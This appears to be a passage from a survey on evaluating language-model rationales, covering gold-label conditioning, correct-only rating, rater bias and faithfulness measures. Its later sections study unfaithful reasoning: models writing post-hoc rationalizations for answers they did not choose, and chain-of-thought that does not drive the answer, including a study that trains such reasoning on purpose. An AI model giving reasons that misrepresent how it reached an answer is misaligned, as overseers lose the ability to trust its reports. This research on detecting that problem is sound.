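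| ECQA | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Raters accepted only about one in twenty CoS-E rationales, so GPT-3's large win over CoS-E is weak evidence of GPT-3's quality. ECQA's rationales contained more new information than GPT-3's and supported the label better, yet raters found them acceptable less often. Poor grammar is one likely reason. Another is that raters couldn't see the other answer options. They often said that ECQA rationales contained too much information, and much of the excess may have been arguments against those hidden options. If so, the control biased the scores against ECQA by more than the slight amount the researchers suspected.

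The size of e-SNLI's lead over GPT-3 also depended on the method. Raters accepted e-SNLI's rationales about 85% of the time and GPT-3's about 50%, but when they compared the two directly, they preferred e-SNLI's by only 49.6% to 40.7%.

Agreement on label support varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for CoS-E and 0.45 for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA rationales, but 0.03 for ECQA, 0.04 for GPT-3's SNLI rationales and −0.12 for e-SNLI. Alpha tends to be low when almost everyone gives the same answer, which may partly explain the ECQA figure. It can't explain the SNLI figures, because those raters were split fairly evenly between "yes" and "no". An average over 250 items may still be informative, but the label support score of any single SNLI rationale is close to noise. The control may have reduced disagreement over answers, but it didn't give raters a shared idea of what it means to support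 an answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how closely acceptability tracked the other ratings, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.31 for grammar, 0.22 for label support, 0.17 for factuality and 0.05 for new information. These are all weak, so a study that reports only acceptability can't replace one that measures label support.

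### From writing rationales to judging them

All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA rationales and 31.5% of its SNLI rationales. These percentages appear to cover all of the roughly 1,250 items per task that the researchers eventually had rated, because they match the totals for that set and not those for the 250 test items. At least two of the three raters accepted 77.9% of the CommonsenseQA rationales and 51.0% of the SNLI rationales.

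Requiring all three raters to accept a rationale amplifies any bias that remains. If each rater independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a good rationale because they can't accept its answer, the chance that all three accept it is 0.95³, or about 86%. About one good rationale in seven would then fail for a reason unrelated to its quality. We can't tell from the study how many of its rejections were of this kind.

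The rationales so far came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Wiegreffe and colleagues then had GPT-3 write four more rationales per item with some randomness. These were worse on average, and all three raters accepted only 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for SNLI. But GPT-3 could often write a good rationale, even though it could not reliably pick it out. At least one of the five rationales per item was acceptable to all three raters on 79.5% of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of SNLI items.

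The researchers therefore trained a smaller language model as a filter. It took the question, the gold label and a rationale as input, and predicted whether people would accept the rationale. The full dataset, including the test items, had about 6,200 rationales and 19,000 human judgments per task. The table shows how often, on the test items, different methods of choosing one rationale out of five selected one that all three raters had accepted.

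| Way of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| The one GPT-3 considered most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| A filter that read only the rationale | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| The full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| A perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The filter that was given only the rationale, without the question or answer, did far better than chance, so some of what raters accept is evidently detectable from the rationale's text alone. The full filter did better still. Selecting rationales with it raised the preference for GPT-3 over ECQA from 45.7% to 70.1%, though with an alpha of only 0.05. The preference for GPT-3 over e-SNLI rose only slightly, from 40.7% to 43.2%.

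The "reframing" in the paper's title is this division of labour, in which the model writes several candidate rationales and people only accept or reject them. Crowdworkers had written the rationales in more than 70% of existing free-text datasets, often badly. Judging is quicker than writing, and several people can judge the same rationale, so researchers can average out individual opinions. Raters spent well under a minute on a task with five rationales and earned $0.20 for it. The 2,973 tasks that produced the CommonsenseQA training and validation judgments would have cost about $600, before the marketplace's fees. The researchers still had to write carefully, because the results depended heavily on their own examples.

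Training a filter on human judgments also makes disagreement bias more harmful. The filter can learn the bias and apply it to every rationale it processes, whereas a biased judgment distorts only an average when people just score finished rationales. The gold-label control gives some protection, but it also limits the results to items whose correct answer is already known, because the filter takes that answer as an input.

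### What the control can and cannot show

The control's main benefit is that every item gets a rating, whether or not GPT-3 could have answered it. Wiegreffe and colleagues thought that evaluating only the items GPT-3 answered correctly might overestimate the quality of rationales, and given GPT-3's accuracy, it would have meant discarding about half of the items. With the control, they could report on a representative sample and check whether rationales were worse on items GPT-3 got wrong. They found that these rationales were no worse in most respects.

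The study can't show how large the bias was. To measure it, the researchers would have needed some raters to judge the same rationales without the instruction to pretend, or to judge rationales for answers other than the gold one, and they did neither. The forms also had no question about whether the rater agreed with the answer, so nobody can compare the ratings of those who agreed with the ratings of those who didn't.

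The study also cannot show which part of the control helped, or whether any did, because it always used the gold label, the hidden options and the instruction together. Replacing predicted labels with gold ones probably helped most, because it removed the answers that raters had the best reason to reject. It is less certain that the instruction helped, since Edwards and Smith's participants still marked down arguments for the other side after a similar one. Pretending that a commonsense answer is right may be easier than setting aside a view on the death penalty, but the GPT-3 study did not test whether its raters managed to do so.

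### Later uses of the control

Some recent studies use a similar instruction without restricting raters to gold labels. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), people read explanations of answers to questions about images and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each one read as reasoning for the candidate answer, "regardless of whether that answer is correct". Step-by-step and persuasive explanations averaged about 4.5, while deliberately mismatched or empty ones averaged about 1.9, even though raters found them fairly readable. People following this instruction can evidently tell reasoning from filler. But that distinction is easy, and with 59 items split among five kinds of explanation, the ratings don't show whether people marked down good reasoning for answers they rejected.

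*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) is about training models to label and explain items the way a particular annotator would. Two raters gave yes-or-no verdicts on the model's rationales and agreed on 82.8% of 600 decisions. They saw the model's predicted labels but were told not to judge only by whether these matched the gold label, so a rationale could pass even if its label was imperfect. But they also had to consider whether the rationale was compatible with the gold explanation, and a rationale for a different label will often fail that test. The gold label may therefore have influenced many of the ratings indirectly.

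Gold-conditioned rationales can also be used without raters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tested whether including rationales in prompt examples improves model performance. In one comparison, models first explained their own predictions. Where a prediction was wrong, they wrote a new rationale for the gold label. With randomly chosen examples, the new rationales raised average performance by 0.067 on e-SNLI but lowered it by 0.035 on ECQA. Giving a model the right answer to explain therefore doesn't reliably produce a more useful rationale, at least for this purpose.

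*Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022) is the closest successor to the GPT-3 study. It used a later version of GPT-3 and Winogrande, a dataset in which the reader fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. The model received the gold label and wrote a general rule to explain it, with X and Y in place of the options so that it couldn't just repeat the answer. Crowdworkers wrote rules for the same items. Saha and colleagues sorted the items from easy to hard by how confidently another model learned the right answer during training.

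On easy items, raters found that GPT-3's rules supported the label almost as well as the human rules did. On hard items, the human rules' win rate on support was 40 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. One of these items says that Helen was curious about how the ball broke the window, because the ___ was hard. The gold answer is "window", since a hard window shouldn't break easily. GPT-3 had that answer in its prompt, but it gave the rule that a hard object is likely to break a softer one, which is true but supports "ball".

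Raters can easily miss this failure if they judge only whether a rationale is true. The failure shows that a model given the correct answer can still argue for the other one. Raters who reject the gold label could even prefer such a rule, because it fits the answer they have in mind.

To deal with disputed labels, Saha and colleagues instead asked the crowdworkers who wrote the rules whether they agreed with each gold label, and discarded the item if they did not. This left fewer doubtful answers for raters to pretend were correct. But doubtful labels are most common among hard items, so the discarded items were not a random sample, and the study lost some of the representativeness that the control was meant to secure.

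## What happens when only correctly answered questions are rated?

Saha and colleagues discarded items to keep disputed labels away from raters. An older method, correct-only evaluation, instead discards the answers the model got wrong, so raters see only the rationales for correct ones. The model explains its own answers in this method, unlike in the GPT-3 study.

### Filtering the questions and the raters

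*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard protocol of this kind for explanations of answers about images. It tested four models on three datasets. VQA-X contains questions about everyday photos, VCR contains multiple-choice questions about film stills, and e-SNLI-VE is a version of e-SNLI with photos in place of written premises. In one e-SNLI-VE item, the hypothesis is that people are flying kites at the beach, but the photo shows people standing on a street, so the gold label is contradiction. One model gave the explanation "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street." Another wrote "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time."

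For each model and dataset, Kayser and colleagues drew 300 questions that the model had answered correctly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first answered each question by choosing from three options. They then saw two unlabelled explanations, one from the dataset and one from the model, and rated how well each justified the answer on the usual scale. Three workers rated each item. If a worker got the question wrong, the researchers discarded that worker's ratings for it.

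Having raters answer the question first makes them think about it before they read any rationale. It also excludes raters who disagree with the gold label, because a rating counts only if the model, the dataset and the rater all chose the same answer. This leaves little room for disagreement bias. Some raters who doubt the gold label will still be included, because a guess among three options is right a third of the time.

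The step also reduces the amount of data. The full design would have produced 21,600 ratings, but Kayser and colleagues report 19,194. About 11% are missing, presumably largely because raters chose the wrong answer. All three raters did so for 34 of the 3,600 model explanations, which therefore got no score. Some of the gold labels in those cases may have been wrong, since the researchers had already found wrong labels while building e-SNLI-VE.

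Marasović and colleagues adapted the protocol for FEB, their benchmark for models that learn to explain from a few dozen examples. Besides e-SNLI and ECQA, FEB includes ComVE, where the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences, and SBIC, where it decides whether a post is offensive. The benchmark splits each dataset at random into training and test items 60 times. From each split, they took the first six items that the model predicted correctly, for a total of 360 per model and task.

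As in e-ViL, FEB's raters answered each item first, then rated a human rationale alongside the model's, which gave them all the same reference point. Kayser and colleagues discarded the ratings of people who answered wrongly, but the FEB form only made raters correct their answer. Someone who preferred another answer could switch to the gold label and still rate the rationale, so a correct answer on this form doesn't show that the rater believes it.

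The researchers dropped the solving step for ECQA. All the rationales still defended the gold label, but some raters may have preferred another option. Agreement on GPT-3's rationales, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.12 on ECQA, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 on the other three tasks. Disagreement over the answers may have lowered it, but ECQA questions are also unusually open-ended, so it's hard to tell how much the missing step mattered.

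### Three averages from one set of ratings

Kayser and colleagues report three scores. S_T is the model's score on the task itself, usually its accuracy. S_E is the average rating of its explanations for correctly answered questions. The overall score is the product of the two:

S_O = S_T × S_E

Multiplying by accuracy has the same effect as giving 0 to every explanation of a wrong answer and averaging over all questions. Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, under which "an explanation is always false when it justifies an incorrect answer". They wanted to avoid rewarding models that explain a few answers well but do poorly on the task.

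Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. Raters who saw all of its rationales would give those for correct answers an average of 0.8 and those for wrong answers an average of 0.4. Depending on the method, the model's score is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4:

| Method | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-only (S_E) | 0.8 | 0.8 | When the model is right, how good do people find its reason? |
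| Rating all items | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.6 | How good do people find its reason on a randomly chosen question? |
| Overall score (S_O) | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.4 | How well does it do at giving right answers with good reasons? |

In general, if p is the model's accuracy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average ratings for correct and wrong answers, the correct-only score exceeds the all-items score by

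(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)

which here is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Collecting more ratings does not shrink this gap. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for tests of faithfulness: the covariance between the measured outcome and correctness, divided by accuracy. In the example, that is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2 again.

Whether 0.8 or 0.6 is the better estimate of the rationales' quality depends on why the rationales for wrong answers got lower ratings. If they are as good as the others, and raters mark them down only because they reject the answers, the true average is 0.8 and correct-only evaluation gives the right figure. If those rationales deserve 0.4, the true average is 0.6 and correct-only evaluation overstates it by a third. If half of the drop is bias, the true average is 0.7 and both estimates are off by 0.1. S_O doesn't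 estimate the quality of rationales in any of these cases, because it also depends on accuracy.

The e-ViL results show how much the choice can matter. These are the scores on two of the three datasets, out of 100:

| Model | VQA-X: S_T | VQA-X: S_E | VQA-X: S_O | VCR: S_T | VCR: S_E | VCR: S_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 20.6 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 28.6 |
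| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 45.5 |

On VQA-X, RVT had the second-best explanations but the lowest overall score, because its question-answering component was less accurate than the other models. Kayser and colleagues had to add that component because RVT's designers had given it the gold answer to explain. On VCR, e-UG's overall score was 2.2 times PJ-X's. Most of that difference came from accuracy, which was 1.8 times as high, while raters scored its explanations only 1.2 times as high.

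Automatic scores can hide the same effect. Marasović and colleagues also used BERTscore, which measures how similar a generated rationale is to the human one, and gave a 0 to every rationale for a wrong answer. On e-SNLI, a model with about 3 billion parameters scored 79.1 and GPT-3 scored 59.8, but the smaller model answered 87.4% of the items correctly and GPT-3 only 65.4%. Dividing each score by accuracy gives about 90.5 for the smaller model and 91.4 for GPT-3, so when GPT-3 was right, its rationales were at least as close to the human ones.

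Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022) followed the same two rules in *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*. People rated rationales for the first 300 correct answers, while every wrong answer received a BERTscore of 0. If the human ratings and BERTscores in such a study rank two models differently, the reason may be the models' accuracy rather than a difference between people's judgment and the automatic measure.

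### Comparing models that got different questions right

When only correctly answered questions are rated, each model is rated on a different set of questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and raters give any model's rationale 0.9 on an easy question and 0.5 on a hard one. A weak model answers 40 easy and 10 hard questions correctly, so its average is (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.82. A strong model answers all 50 easy questions and 40 hard ones correctly, so its average is (50 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5) / 90 ≈ 0.72. The strong model scores lower because a larger share of its rated rationales are for questions that are hard to explain. Even if its rationales scored 0.05 higher on every question, it would average only 0.77.

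Kayser and colleagues shuffled each test set once and took the first 300 correct answers from each model, so that the sets of rated questions would overlap as much as possible. They rejected the obvious alternative of rating only the questions that all the models answered correctly, because future models might not answer the same questions correctly and because it would bias the test towards questions the weakest model could answer.

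The questions rated for two models can still have little overlap. On VCR, e-UG answered about 70% of questions correctly, so it would have needed roughly 430 questions to collect 300 correct answers. PJ-X answered 39% correctly and would have needed about 770. It would have answered only about 170 of the first 430 correctly, so about 130 of its 300 rated questions would have come after the point where e-UG's sample ended.

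Raters scored the human rationales on every model's questions, which provides a partial check. If the human rationales scored higher on one model's set, that set was probably easier to explain. But Marasović and colleagues averaged these scores across models, which hides any such difference. In an appendix, Kayser and colleagues also counted how often raters scored a model's explanation at least as high as the human one for the same question. This partly adjusts for easy questions and strict raters, and e-UG still came first.

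The FEB results include another example of the problem. The "3B" columns are for the model with about 3 billion parameters, and plausibility is the average rating out of 100:

| Task | 3B accuracy | 3B plausibility | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 plausibility | Human plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 | 41.6 | 65.4 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 65.9 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0 | 33.4 | 74.0 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
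| SBIC | 71.7 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 78.5 | 43.4 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

GPT-3 was less accurate than the smaller model on three of the four tasks, but raters preferred its rationales on all four. On e-SNLI it led by only 0.8 points, 42.4 to 41.6. Marasović and colleagues had meant to rate equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction items, since some labels are harder to explain than others. GPT-3's rationales scored 27.1 for entailment, 66.0 for neutral and 43.8 for contradiction. These average 45.6, above its reported 42.4, so the three labels can't have had equal weight. GPT-3 probably answered too few neutral items correctly to fill their share. The smaller model's three scores do average its reported 41.6, so with equal weights GPT-3 would have led by 4 points.

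SBIC's inoffensive posts also raise the averages. They made up half of its rated items, and models soon learned to explain them with a stock sentence saying that the post implies nothing offensive. GPT-3 scored 92.7 on inoffensive posts and 52.6 on offensive ones. Counting only SBIC's offensive posts lowers GPT-3's average over the four tasks from 50.6 to 45.6, and the human average from 76.3 to 72.6.

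Rating only correctly answered questions also keeps answers that were right by chance. ComVE has two options, and GPT-3 chose the right one 74% of the time. If it answered some questions reliably and picked at random on the rest, it would have answered 48% reliably and another 26% correctly by chance, so about a third of its correct answers would be lucky. Real models don't divide questions this sharply, but a correct answer still doesn't guarantee that the model had a reason to give.

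### What raters made of the wrong answers

Chen and colleagues had people rate rationales for wrong answers as well as correct ones. They used the FEB tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, and drew 350 items per task at random from all of its predictions. The raters were two graduate students and a PhD student. The table shows how often the answer was correct, depending on whether the average rating was high enough to count as plausible:

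| Task | Correct when the rationale was plausible | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| SBIC | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| e-SNLI | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| ECQA | 77.2% | 47.6% |

On every task, plausible rationales came with correct answers more often than implausible ones did. The e-SNLI difference is weak evidence, because the percentages imply that only about 22 to 39 of the 350 items had wrong answers. The differences on SBIC and ECQA are much larger.

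These figures also undermine the assumption that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false. On ECQA, 22.8% of the plausible rationales supported a wrong answer. If the model was right on about 66% of the sample, as it was on the whole benchmark, raters found roughly 70% of its rationales for correct answers plausible, and 40% of those for wrong answers. S_O would give every rationale for a wrong answer a 0.

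Several causes could explain the drop from 70% to 40%. Chen and colleagues expected plausible reasons to be harder to write for wrong answers than for correct ones. A difficult question could also cause both a wrong answer and a bad explanation. Evidence from gold-conditioned rationales is mixed on whether difficult questions get worse explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3's rationales were mostly no worse on items it had answered wrongly, while Saha and colleagues found that it explained hard items much worse than people did.

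Disagreement bias could produce the same figures. Suppose 70% of the rationales for wrong answers were also good, but raters rejected three in seven of these because they disagreed with the answer, again leaving 40%. Chen and colleagues asked raters to judge the rationale but not to say which answer they would have chosen, so their results can't show how much of the drop came from the rationales and how much from the raters.

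The cause mattered little for their purpose, which was to find the model's correct answers without gold labels. A low rating can help detect a wrong answer even if it is unfair to the rationale. They replaced the human raters with an automatic estimate of plausibility and retrained the model on the answers whose rationales scored highest. Its accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points on each task.

### Recent practice

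Some researchers still rate rationales only for correct answers. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models on three datasets that the models had not been trained on. They took the first 15 items per class that each model predicted correctly, 1,560 in all, so the model's answer always matched the gold label. They paid 468 people to rate the rationales. Raters saw the gold label and did not have to solve the item first, but a rater who disagreed with the label could still mark the rationale down.

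Yang and colleagues also scored rationales with a model trained on human judgments from the GPT-3 study, this time including rationales for wrong predictions. More accurate models tended to get higher scores. However, they gave the scoring model the gold label for every item, even when the rationale defended a different label. A good argument for "contradiction" is a poor defence of "neutral", so inaccurate models were bound to lose points. The result is therefore weak evidence that accurate models explain their answers better.

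*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language models that judge which of two answers is better, restricts ratings to correct verdicts because the rating form labels the better answer "Answer A", and a rationale for the opposite verdict would refer to the answers the wrong way round. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explainable AI, cites a recommendation to use only predictions that are both correct and sufficiently confident, so that accuracy does not affect the measured quality of explanations. The confidence requirement probably removes even more of the difficult questions.

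Other recent work also evaluates explanations of wrong answers. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) scores explanations of answers about images and gives examples of incorrect answers whose explanations scored highly. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), 17 people evaluated a system that answers questions about documents and marks the regions it relied on. They recognised its correct answers as correct 88% of the time and its wrong answers as wrong 91% of the time. When they saw only the visual explanation and answered the question themselves, they found the correct answer 88% of the time if the system had been right and 15% if it had been wrong. These explanations were not free-text rationales, but they helped people notice mistakes, which a study that rated only correct answers could not have measured.

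## What does a rationale written for a given correct answer tell us about the model?

When a model explains its own answers, raters can see how it justifies its mistakes. Giving it the gold label hides those mistakes. Suppose a model would have answered "couch" to the question about Danny and his flight, but researchers tell it that the answer is "bed" and ask why. It will write a reason for "bed", and raters may rightly find that reason good. Their rating measures how well the model can justify a given answer, but it provides no evidence about how the model would have justified "couch".

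### Rationales for questions GPT-3 got wrong

In an appendix, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether GPT-3 could write convincing rationales even for items it could not answer. To get its answers, they removed the word "why?" and the example rationales from the prompt. GPT-3 answered 50.8% of CommonsenseQA items and 46% of SNLI items correctly, compared with 20% and 33% for guessing.

They then split the ratings by whether GPT-3's own answer had been right. On the items it got wrong, GPT-3 had written a rationale for an answer it had not given. All scores run from −1 to 1. "General" means that raters could judge the statement's truth without more information. For "amount of information", 0 is ideal and negative scores mean too little information.

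| GPT-3's own answer | General | Factual | Grammatical | New information | Supports the label | Amount of information | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| SNLI, right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| SNLI, wrong | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

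Wiegreffe and colleagues report that most qualities of the rationales, including acceptability, varied little between questions GPT-3 had gotten right and those it had gotten wrong. Raters accepted about three quarters of the CommonsenseQA rationales in both groups, and they accepted SNLI rationales slightly more often when GPT-3 had been wrong.

Label support on CommonsenseQA is an exception. Raters found the new information relevant about 85% of the time when GPT-3 had been right and 65% when it had been wrong, a gap too big to be chance. However, they answered this question only if they had found new information, which they did for about 50% of the items GPT-3 got right and 65% of those it got wrong. Multiplying the two shares shows that roughly 42% of the rationales in each group had information that was both new and relevant. GPT-3 seems to have restated the correct answer more often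 when it had chosen that answer itself, and to have added more, but less relevant, information when it had not.

The SNLI comparison is weaker because lucky guesses are an even bigger problem here than on ComVE. GPT-3 could have scored 46% by solving only 19% of the items and guessing on the rest, in which case more than half of its correct answers would have been luck. Splitting the items by correctness therefore poorly separates those GPT-3 understood from those it did not.

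### Do the ratings show that the rationales are unfaithful?

Wiegreffe and colleagues infer from the similar ratings that GPT-3's explanations are "not faithful enough to use in real-world applications". The ratings support part of this conclusion. If GPT-3 can justify an answer it did not give about as acceptably as one it did, a good rationale for an answer does not indicate that the model would choose it.

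But the ratings don't show that GPT-3's rationales for its own answers are unfaithful. On the items GPT-3 got wrong, it had chosen a different answer, so its rationale for the gold label couldn't reflect its own choice. On the items it got right, it still wrote the rationale with the gold label provided. Similarly, hearing a barrister argue an assigned side doesn't tell us whether she gives an honest account of her own opinion. Lower ratings on the items GPT-3 got wrong wouldn't have settled the question either, because they could simply have meant that hard questions are hard to explain.

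Wiegreffe and colleagues also suggest two reasons why GPT-3 could explain answers it had not chosen. First, decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, may have worked poorly. It doesn't always produce the answer best supported by the information stored in the model, so GPT-3 may have had the information to answer correctly and still produced a different answer. If so, the gold-conditioned rationale could be a better guide to that information than the answer was. Second, GPT-3 may have stored facts about the other options. A model with a lot of information about both beds and couches can produce a sensible rationale for either.

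We could learn more by having the model explain wrong options too. If raters liked those rationales as much as the ones for gold labels, the model's ability to justify an answer would have little to do with knowing which answer is right. The GPT-3 study did not include such rationales. Palta and colleagues' experiment suggests that a later model can write them, since GPT-4o's arguments for wrong options made people find those options more plausible.

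Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that models that explain gold labels could lead people to put unwarranted trust in an AI system, and they advise against deploying GPT-3's explanations until researchers understand the phenomenon better. Someone who reads 250 correct answers with mostly sensible reasons may assume that GPT-3 produced both, although it would have got about half of the answers wrong on its own.

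### Writing a rationale backwards from the answer

Researchers had models write rationales for given answers before GPT-3. In 2019, Rajani and colleagues trained a language model on the CoS-E rationales in two ways. In the "reasoning" setting, the prompt gave the question and options and ended with "commonsense says", so the model wrote a rationale before an answer had been chosen. In the "rationalization" setting, the prompt also gave an answer, followed by "because". The answer was the gold label in training and a predicted label afterwards. They did not count rationales written this second way as commonsense reasoning, but thought such text could make a model easier to interpret.

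Rationales written before the answer (reasoning) and after it (rationalization) were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned. For a question about where someone put the food for a long hike, the reasoning version was "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and the rationalization was "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". People who saw only the rationale picked the model's answer from three options 42% of the time with either version. A rater therefore can't reliably tell from the text whether the answer came first.

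In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used rationalization to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model first wrote a rationale and an answer for each question, and the researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers. When it missed a question, they marked the correct option in the prompt and had it try again. They then deleted the hints and trained the model on both sets of rationales, as if it had written them all unaided. They repeated this cycle with the improved model.

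In their notation, a model working alone samples its rationale r from p(r | x), where x is the question. With the answer y in the prompt, it samples from p(r | x, y). Including the answer is useful because the second distribution can contain good rationales that the model would almost never reach by itself. For the same reason, ratings of those rationales can't replace ratings of the rationales the model writes without the answer.

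The hinted rationales raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on grade-school mathematics only from 10.1% to 10.7%. A model can evidently learn something from them. The rationales' quality was harder to check, because a CommonsenseQA answer can be right even when the reasoning is poor. In one recurring fault, a rationale said that the answer must have a certain property and asserted that the correct option had it, without explaining why.

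Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied the long step-by-step reasoning that current models write. They gave a model a question with a finished response and had it write reasoning that would lead there. One of their measures, trajectory anchoring, is how much the visible response reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word or word fragment:

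trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, response, text so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If seeing the response makes no difference to what the model writes next, the result is 0.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the response, from 41.9 to 40.2 on Peng and colleagues' normalized scale, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. That explanation is speculative, but the measurement shows that a rationale can depend heavily on a given answer without repeating it. By contrast, having the model first write an abstract outline of the steps, without specific values, lowered trajectory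 anchoring to 33.3.

Training on reasoning written with the answer in view can be harmful. After such training, Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Peng and colleagues partly blame the training data, which contained little competition-level mathematics, so the visible answers can't account for the whole drop. In a smaller comparison on open-ended requests, reasoning written with the response in view scored 44.0, against 45.2 for ordinary reasoning.

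*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same set-up to produce bad reasoning on purpose. It trains a model to reason post hoc, meaning that the model justifies an answer already settled. The training prompts give the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning to go with it.

### Is a model's reasoning for its own answer more faithful?

Even when a model chooses its own answer, its rationale may not give the real reasons for it. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated a model's initial belief from the probability it gave each option when it answered without reasoning, then had it write a rationale before answering. In their closest analysis, of Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, higher initial confidence went with rationales that were shorter, said less against the other options and more often supported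 the initial answer. These are correlations, and easy questions may need less explanation. But they are what we would expect if the rationale partly defended an answer the model already favored.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests why this may be common. A model that is already confident in an answer gains little by working it out again, and if it makes a mistake in doing so, it may do better to return to its first answer. The researchers had some success using a simple classifier to read one reasoning model's final answer from its internal activity, but little success changing the answer by altering that activity.

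A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and made it answer at once. Their measure is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 95% from the first token to the last, CIR is 0, and the reasoning made no measurable difference.

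Yu and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning was sufficient. They deleted the explicit answer from it and asked a second model to answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the two answers agreed.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 tasks with rewards for correct final answers only, CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. Adding rewards for CIR and sufficiency raised both measures without lowering accuracy. These results show that correct answers and detailed reasoning can improve separately. The models were small, so the results are not an estimate of how often the strongest current models write reasoning they don't use.

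This test doesn't work for gold-conditioned rationales. With the gold label in the prompt, the model can give that answer with near certainty before it writes the rationale, so CIR would be close to 0 however good the rationale was. Researchers can find out whether a rationale affected an answer only if the model could have answered differently.

### Discounting rationales that give the answer away

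A model that has the gold label can also repeat it, as GPT-3 did when it wrote "After peeing, the bladder is empty." Anyone reading that sentence can pick the right option, but it leaves out the reason, that peeing drains the bladder, so a model could write it without knowing anything about bladders.

Researchers can't reject every rationale that reveals its label, because good reasons usually reveal it too. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that a reader could work out the label from the rationale alone for about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Their score, LAS, measures how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's answer, adjusted for this leakage.

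The observer is another language model. It predicts the answer from the question alone, from the rationale alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the rationale alone, the rationale counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for the two groups and average the results:

gain = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

LAS = (gain for leaking rationales + gain for non-leaking rationales) / 2

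Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 50% to 45%. The average gain over all 100 is 19 points, but LAS is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 because it weights the two groups equally.

Hase and colleagues compared models that wrote a rationale before choosing an answer with models that wrote one for a particular answer. They built each kind with a two-stage design, where rationales were an input to the model that chose the answer, and with a joint design, where a single model learned both to answer and to explain.

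| Rationales | LAS on CommonsenseQA | LAS on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
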